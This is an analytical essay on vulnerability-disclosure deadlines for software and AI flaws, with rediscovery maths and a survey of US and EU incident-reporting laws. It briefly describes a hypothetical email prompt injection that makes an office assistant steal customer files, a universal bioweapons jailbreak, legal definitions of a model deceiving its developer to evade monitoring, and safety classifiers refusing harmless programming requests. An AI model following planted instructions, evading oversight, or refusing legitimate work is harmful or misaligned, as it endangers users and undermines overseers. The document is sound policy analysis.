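OpenAI published its policy on reporting flaws in other people's software in June 2025. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) calls the approach "developer-friendly" and leaves timelines open by default, because the company expected its models to find more complex bugs that would take longer to fix. Under the September 2025 version of its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, OpenAI usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the maintainer can't be reached or isn't acting diligently, if the law requires it, or if publication is essential to protect people. It also reserves the right to depart from the policy altogether.

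Anthropic, by contrast, is shortening its deadlines. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, replaces the 90-day limit with 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest. The new limits apply to reports made from 1 January 2027. A critical flaw reported that day has a deadline of 31 January, while one reported the day before has a deadline of 31 March.

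Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, a rule many other reporters copied. It kept that limit when it revised its policy in July 2025. If the vendor fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install the update.

| | Anthropic, reports before 2027 | Anthropic, reports from 2027 | OpenAI | Project Zero (July 2025 policy) |
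|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit if there is no fix | 90 days | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | None | 90 days |
| Wait after a fix before full details | 45 days | 30 days | None set | 30 days |
| Limit if attackers are using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days | None, but OpenAI may publish | 7 days |
| If the maintainer does not reply | Anthropic aims to bring in a coordinator after 30 days | Anthropic aims to bring in a coordinator after 15 days | OpenAI may publish or tell a coordinator | The 90-day limit still applies |

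Anthropic admits that it still hasn't published some high- and critical-severity reports that are more than 90 days old. It is giving the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days, after which it will publish the reports on its dashboard. Many of the delays may have been sensible, but maintainers who saw Anthropic miss the old deadline have less reason to expect it to keep the new one.

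Anthropic will also agree on a different schedule for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require changes to a technical standard. The new limits do not cover findings that no human has reviewed.

### The argument from rediscovery

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The longer an embargo lasts, the more likely somebody else is to have found the flaw.

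Suppose an embargo lasts *T* days and other people find the flaw at random, at an average rate of *r* per day. If the embargo is divided into *n* short intervals, the chance that nobody else finds the flaw in a given interval is about 1 − *rT*/*n*. The chance that nobody else finds it during the whole embargo is about (1 − *rT*/*n*)^*n*, which approaches e^(−*rT*) as the intervals get shorter. The chance that at least one other person finds it is therefore 1 − e^(−*rT*).

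| Rate of rediscovery | Within 30 days | Within 45 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.001 (one finder every 1,000 days on average) | 3% | 4% | 9% |
| *r* = 0.01 (one every 100 days) | 26% | 36% | 59% |
| *r* = 0.05 (one every 20 days) | 78% | 89% | 99% |

At the lowest rate, a shorter embargo makes little difference because rediscovery is unlikely anyway. At the highest rate, someone else will probably find the flaw even within 30 days. Cutting the limit from 90 days to 30 reduces the chance of rediscovery most, by 38 percentage points, when *r* is about 0.018, or one finder every 55 days.

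Nobody has published a good estimate of *r*. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is becoming more common but gives no figure. It could publish the share of its reports that maintainers had already received from someone else without revealing anything about the flaws.

The PHP case is only limited evidence of a high rediscovery rate. OpenAI reported the same root cause on the same day as Calif, and Wiz followed 13 days later, but Calif was working in OpenAI's programme with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the first two discoveries were hardly independent. PHP is also an unusually attractive target. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had scanned it earlier in the year, although the Foundation does not credit that scan with finding the flaw. For well over a year after 2024 there seems to have been no outside report, and then several arrived within weeks.

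That pattern does not fit a constant rate. Finders use the same few models, so a new release can lead many of them to the same flaw at once. Suppose the rate is 0.002 per day for the first 30 days of an embargo, then rises to 0.03 when a stronger model becomes widely available. The chance of rediscovery is 6% by day 30 but 84% by day 90. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports a similar concern from OpenAI that defenders may have little time if publicly available tools are close behind the models making the discoveries. A reporter who knows that such a release is coming should probably shorten the embargo, whatever the policy's standard limit.

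The formula also counts every finder as a threat, but OpenAI and Wiz reported what they found. If one finder in ten is an attacker, an overall rate of 0.01 means a rate of 0.001 for attackers, and the risk over 90 days drops from 59% to 9%. Still, when someone rediscovers a flaw and reports it, that suggests an attacker could find it too.

### Time to repair and time to install

PHP needed 71 days from Calif's report to the release, with several people working on the problem full time and eventually around the clock. That would have met Anthropic's old 90-day deadline but missed the 60-day deadline that Transluce sets for flaws in AI systems. Under Anthropic's new rule, the deadline would have passed on 10 September, before OpenAI reported its last set of attacks. Anthropic would surely have agreed to an extension, although its examples of reasons for one don't include PHP's difficulty, which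 was compatibility with other software.

Publishing on day 30 would have given every attacker 41 days to exploit an unpatched flaw. A short deadline therefore helps only if it usually makes the repair faster. Suppose a flaw would take 71 days to fix without pressure, and attackers find such flaws at a rate of 0.001 per day. They have a 7% chance of finding it before the fix, or 3% if maintainers fix it within 30 days. If the maintainers miss the deadline and the reporter publishes, attackers are certain to learn of it. The deadline therefore lowers the risk only if maintainers meet it at least about 96% of the time. If attackers find flaws at a rate of 0.01 per day, meeting it about two-thirds of the time is enough. This comparison is still too favorable to the short deadline, because publication informs all attackers at once, while rediscovery may inform only one.

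Anthropic argues that AI can also speed up repairs, and it includes a patch or mitigation with its reports where it can. Supplying a patch should work for a missing bounds check, but in 2024 PHP's security team had several candidate fixes and could not choose between them. A deadline might have forced a decision, but nobody outside the team was waiting for one, and the repair became urgent only once there was a working attack.

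Maintainers also have to deal with reports that turn out to be wrong. Daubois, a member of the PHP security team, writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026) that the team published 15 CVEs between 1 July and mid-October and closed 106 reports as invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, about seven for every CVE. The team still had a backlog, and Daubois notes that ruling out a report of raw model output takes as long as confirming a real bug.

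Even valid reports can overwhelm a project. If each of the 948 Linux flaws took a maintainer four hours to check and fix, the total would be about 3,800 hours, or a month's work for 24 people. A 30-day deadline might be reasonable for any one of those flaws but impossible to meet for all of them at once. Anthropic's promise to agree on a sustainable pace before sending many findings to one project may therefore matter more than the length of the deadline. But holding reports back also leaves those flaws unfixed for longer.

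A patch protects users only once they install it. WordPress had an emergency in July 2026, after the security company Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to take over default installations. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* describes attackers installing hidden access tools on vulnerable servers. Searchlight Cyber says that attacks began less than two days after the patch, too soon for anyone who updates software once a month.

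Searchlight gave its own customers a two-day head start, which helps them but makes protection depend on who pays. After the PHP case, OpenAI proposed choosing early recipients by how many others they protect, how long they need to act and whether they can keep the details confidential, with maintainers making the final decision. This is fairer, although Chainguard was the kind of recipient those criteria would favour.

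Some systems will never get a fix. Greig cites an analysis by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal that found at least 758,000 internet addresses running versions of PHP that no longer receive updates, compared with 85,000 running the releases that were current before the emergency. The security firm Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might not receive a patch. For those servers, withholding details for 30 or 45 days after the fix only postpones the danger. OpenAI has asked whether operators should be allowed to use a vulnerability to patch systems they own but can no longer log in to. That might protect some abandoned servers, but attacking a live system can crash it.

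Withholding details may not delay attackers much. A patch to open-source software shows which lines have changed, and an AI model can help work out why. Even without AI, withholding an exploit did not always stop others from building one. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* describes a similar memory-limit flaw from 2004. Stefan Esser, who found it, considered it too serious to release an exploit for, but two companies built their own.

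### Announcing that a report exists

A reporter can tell the public that a flaw exists long before describing it. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of this approach. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires. It began the trial mainly because a fix often reaches the original product long before it reaches the companies that have built that product into their own. Early notice lets those companies prepare and lets everyone else see how long the vendor has been working on the fix.

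PHP gave notice much later. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) reproduces the maintainers' announcement, which included the release time of 14:00 UTC and the two severity scores, but not the affected versions or the nature of the flaws. Website owners could arrange for someone to be at work at that time. The maintainers also reserved the right to release the fix earlier if details became public.

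AI makes early notices riskier. When finding a flaw took an expert weeks, knowing that a large product contained one was little help to an attacker. Now an attacker can point a model at the named product and pay for it to keep looking. If a notice doubled the rate of rediscovery from 0.01 to 0.02 per day, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days would rise from 59% to 83%. The effect would be greatest for a small program with few places to search. For PHP, a notice in August that read only "critical flaw reported" would probably have led many people to search for the flaw, so it was sensible to wait until the fix was nearly ready. A reporter who finds flaws in many small projects could publish monthly totals at first and name each project closer to its release date.

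### Proving when a finder held a report

A reporter can also use a *cryptographic hash function* to prove later that it had a finding on a certain date, without revealing anything about the finding at the time. The function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, 64 of them in the case of SHA-256, a common one. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to make a second file with the same string.

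The reporter first adds a long random number to the report. Without it, an outsider could guess thousands of likely versions of a short report, hash them and look for a match. The reporter then publishes the hash of the report and number somewhere that records the date independently, such as a public archive, because it could alter the date on its own website. After the embargo, the reporter releases the report and the random number. Anyone can then repeat the calculation, and if the hashes match, the reporter must have had that exact file by the recorded date.

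Anthropic appears to have used this method in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview while most of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. It published hashes of some of the withheld reports and promised to release the documents once disclosure was complete. Such hashes let readers check that a company didn't write its evidence after making its claims. Anthropic's November post on deadlines doesn't mention hashes, so it is unclear whether the company will use them for routine reports.

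A published hash shows that a report existed by a certain date, but not that the report is correct or that the reporter found the flaw independently. A company could also publish a hundred hashes and later reveal only the ten reports that turned out well, so readers should count the hashes whose reports remain unpublished. Most importantly for disclosure, a hash does not show when the reporter told anyone. If Amazon had published a hash of its Fable 5 report in June, the public would know that the report existed by then, but not when Anthropic received it. The recipient can supply that date by publishing it with the same hash.

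### Flaws in AI models

Rediscovery is at least as likely for jailbreaks as for software flaws. Anyone with an account can try prompts, and several people came across ChatGPT's repeated-word behaviour within weeks of each other. The case for short embargoes is therefore strong, and the main arguments against them are weaker than they are for software flaws. The developers of leading models are large companies, not volunteers with a backlog. When they fix a hosted model, every user gets the change at once, so publication doesn't need to wait another 30 days for people to install it. The fix also doesn't give attackers a patch to study, although they can still probe the new safeguards.

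The exception is a model with downloadable weights. As with the old PHP servers, no deadline will get every copy fixed.

Early notices are also safer for AI models. Attackers learn almost nothing from a notice that someone has reported a jailbreak in a leading chatbot, because they already assume jailbreaks exist and are looking for them. Customers can use the date of the notice to measure how long the developer takes to respond. A notice should be vaguer if the flaw is in an unusual component, such as a tool for reading one kind of file, since naming the component would narrow attackers' search.

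A reporter may never be able to publish a prompt that produces weapons instructions, and the public cannot check a hash without the original file. The reporter could therefore make separate hashes of the prompt and of a description of the flaw, its success rate and the dates. The reporter could publish the description after the embargo and show the prompt only to a trusted evaluator, who would confirm that it matched its hash.

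## Legal reporting deadlines and protection for researchers

Anthropic could cut its 90-day limit to 30 days because it had set the limit itself. Two US laws and two EU laws set reporting deadlines that companies cannot change. These deadlines mostly apply after an attack or serious harm, and the reports go to officials, not the public.

### What companies must report

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A federal executive order targets state AI laws, but JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the order does not override them by itself.

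Both laws apply to developers of *frontier models*, general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They require reports of *critical safety incidents*, which the text of the California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), divides into four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
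- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions.

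Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software products to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The Act also covers online processing that a product needs to work, so it probably applies to an assistant built into office software. It may not apply to a chatbot that exists only as a website.

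Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report *serious incidents*. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act requires reports "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, sets specific deadlines. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

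| Law | Trigger | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | When the developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | When the developer determines that one has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services; in imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 |
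| Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | When the manufacturer becomes aware | 24 hours for a warning and 72 hours for details. For a vulnerability, a final report 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | A national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The manufacturer must tell affected users |
| AI Act and Code | Serious incident | When the developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No automatic publication |

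When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. If a developer has enough facts on 3 March to believe that an incident has occurred, but does not confirm it until 20 March, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) would make the report due on 6 March. California's deadline would be 18 March if "discovering" an incident means having good reason to believe it occurred, or 4 April if it means confirming it. New York's wording is better because it gives a developer no reason to prolong an investigation.

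### A voluntary timetable from industry

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and other organisations, has proposed a voluntary system called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), published on 4 August, takes NASA's confidential aviation reporting system as an example. SAFE would collect reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for controls that fail repeatedly, and publish recommendations.

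Members would have 72 hours to notify affected customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports further deadlines of four business days, 30 days and 90 days. The later steps include a preliminary public report and an update on remediation. The update would go beyond the four laws, none of which sets a date for telling the public whether a repair is complete.

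The Linux Foundation's announcement gives no deadlines and emphasises confidentiality and learning over blame. It describes the document as a draft for discussion, so the timetable may change. A company that disliked the final version could decline to join.

### A jailbreak and an attack under each rule

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, an AI company receives a report from an outside tester who has found a universal jailbreak that gets detailed instructions for biological weapons out of the company's best model. The company searches its logs and finds no sign that anyone else has used the jailbreak.

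That same morning, its engineers confirm that attackers have been sending emails with hidden instructions to customers of its office assistant, which runs on the same model. The assistant followed the instructions, and the attackers stole files from forty customers.

| Rule | Universal jailbreak, found only in testing | Prompt injection, already exploited |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No report | No report, unless the theft leads to harm on a far larger scale |
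| Cyber Resilience Act | No compulsory report | Warning by 9 a.m. on 2 March, details by 9 a.m. on 4 March, and notice to affected users |
| AI Act and Code | No incident report, but perhaps a new risk assessment | Probably a report by 6 March, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| SAFE draft | Perhaps, as a near miss | Notice to customers by 9 a.m. on 4 March, if the clock starts on discovery |

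The state laws don't cover the prompt injection because the harm falls below their threshold. A hijacked assistant arguably evades its user's control, one of the kinds of conduct they list, but the theft of some files would cause far less than a billion dollars in damage. Other laws may still apply. If the files contained Europeans' personal data, for example, the EU's data protection law would generally give the organisation responsible for the data 72 hours to notify the authorities.

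The jailbreak is closer to the disasters the state laws were written for, but the company does not have to report it to either state because no harm has resulted. SB 53 could still limit what the company tells others, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A company that knew about the jailbreak but advertised that its safeguards reliably stopped weapons requests could violate that prohibition.

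SB 53 also limits one of Anthropic's arguments about Fable 5, that weaker models could do the same thing. The law disregards risks from information that people can already get elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model", so the same answer from a rival chatbot does not count.

The AI Office might learn of the jailbreak indirectly through the Code of Practice. Developers who sign the Code must review their safety framework if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate, for example because a mitigation has become less effective. They must give the AI Office any updated framework within five business days of confirming it. If a developer decides that the jailbreak requires no update, the AI Office might not learn of it.

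### Flaws that have not yet caused harm

Among the compulsory rules, the state laws' clause on deceptive models comes closest to covering a flaw early, because it applies even if nobody has been hurt. But it covers only a model's own behavior and excludes tests designed to provoke that behavior. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a report without proof of damage, but only if an attacker has exploited the flaw. Probably none of the four laws would have required companies to report EchoLeak, the gap in Copilot's audit log, CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent or Amazon's jailbreak, because nobody has publicly confirmed that attackers used any of them.

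Other industries do collect reports of near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses how the United States might combine thresholds for mandatory reporting with voluntary channels. Near-miss reports could help AI regulators learn about weak safeguards before a catastrophe occurs.

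A duty to report every jailbreak would be a mistake. Testers find narrow jailbreaks all the time, and a developer that had to report each one would have a reason to test less. The regulator would also accumulate working attacks. A narrower duty could cover only universal jailbreaks that get a model to help with weapons and still work 30 days after the developer confirms them. Developers could avoid reporting by fixing the jailbreak within that time, and the report could leave out the prompt.

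The public will learn little even from compulsory reports. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California officials may share reports with legislators and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) notes that even those copies may be redacted to protect trade secrets. The yearly summaries must be anonymous, which is difficult when only a handful of companies train frontier models. If the office receives one report in a year, it may have to remove nearly everything useful to avoid identifying the company.

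### The legal position of an outside researcher

These laws require developers to report, but they do little to protect the person who found the flaw. In the United States, the main computer-misuse law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are entitled to obtain.

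That helps the tester with the biological jailbreak, who only typed prompts into a service open to her. But the Court did not decide whether a contractual restriction alone can put something off limits. The researcher who tested the benefits chatbot took a bigger risk, because her file opened strangers' records. Testing with fictitious applicants would have protected both her and those strangers.

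Since 2022, Justice Department policy has directed federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting. Because it is about security flaws, someone who studies sycophancy or bias cannot be sure it applies.

A developer is more likely to close a researcher's account than to take her to court. Terms of service commonly prohibit attempts to get past safeguards, and automated bans may not distinguish researchers from attackers. Without an account, a researcher cannot check whether the developer's fix works. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) therefore asked developers to protect researchers from both legal action and account bans.

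Anthropic's disclosure policy stops short of this, because it excludes adversarial testing of models.

Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test in good faith and publish their findings. The evaluators must keep the service running, handle sensitive data responsibly, avoid endangering the public, and not use their findings to coerce anyone. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which has to allow publication within 30 business days unless a heightened systemic risk justifies a longer delay.

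Six weeks is shorter than Transluce's 60 days. It is also hard to reconcile with bounty agreements that have no end date, although a developer could often invoke the exception for weapons jailbreaks. The Code binds only companies that sign it, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not. A researcher probably could not enforce the promise in court, since developers make it to show the Commission that they comply with the AI Act.

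SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law does not protect outside evaluation providers from retaliation for making reports or taking part in government investigations. Members of the public can send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. SB 53 also requires frontier developers to publish a way to contact them, but it does not require them to answer, so a researcher in Barton-Cooper's position could still get only an automated reply.

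### Ten state bills without a safe harbour

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten measures in seven states, including the four that have become law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten creates a new offence for researchers or contains a safe harbour for authorised, good-faith security research that uses a frontier model. The review mainly covers people who use AI to test other software, not people who test the AI itself.

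Disclose.io sees an indirect risk for researchers. A bill might require a large developer to plan for cyberattacks that could kill 50 people. Ordinary security tests don't cause harm on that scale, but the developer has to act before a disaster, so it restricts the capability that might lead to one. This gives it another reason to refuse when a customer asks its model for help examining a server, and most of the bills give it no reason to check whether the server's owner has agreed to the test.

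The review presents this as an inference and acknowledges that AI companies were already refusing such requests. Safeguards can obstruct legitimate work without any of these laws. For example, the new classifier for Fable 5 flags more harmless programming requests than before. It would therefore be hard to show how many refusals the state laws caused.

Whether a bill covers authorized security testing depends on its wording. Michigan's HB 4668 covers cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by" a model and does not distinguish attackers from testers hired by the system's owner. California and several other states cover only cyberattacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight. That excludes tests directed by a person, but it could include an AI agent's overnight scan of a client's network if no one is watching the agent.

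Connecticut handles authorised testing best. It defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised, or goes beyond what was authorised, and that impairs data or a system. An authorised test is therefore not a cyberattack, no matter how much of it an agent carries out alone. However, Disclose.io notes that this is only a definition. It excludes authorised tests from the risks that a developer must plan for, but it is not a safe harbour, which would stop the developer from treating those tests as misuse. The definition also does not protect a researcher who jailbreaks a model without permission.

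### The AI flaw reporting bill in Congress

Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, H.R. 9333, would cover the jailbreak that the four laws do not cover. In the substitute text before the House Science Committee, an AI flaw includes any conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system, regardless of "malicious intent or related harm". This would include universal jailbreaks and probably sycophancy, which do not fit easily into the federal clearinghouse for software flaws.

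*Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, compares the bill's plan to NIST's National Vulnerability Database and describes a programme through which AI developers can disclose flaws in their own models. The bill itself also envisages reports from universities, non-profits and civil society groups. A university or research institution could run the planned database instead of NIST.

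NIST would work with industry and researchers on common definitions, ways to rank flaws by severity, and methods for reporting them. It would handle incidents through a separate process, first considering whether voluntary tracking was useful and worth the cost. NIST would report to Congress within three years of the bill becoming law.

The bill sets no deadline for reporting a flaw and gives researchers no safe harbour. A researcher who reported a jailbreak to the database could still lose her account for finding it. NIST could recommend such protection as part of its work on disclosure norms, but developers would not have to follow it.

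The bill has made little visible progress since June. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Another of the science committee's bills, which would establish CAISI in law, could affect who does the work. The committee advanced it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

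Another House bill introduced the same day would require reporting from frontier developers whose models have dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) aims to improve how the government tracks AI security and safety incidents and risks. Both bills have the same January deadline as H.R. 9333.
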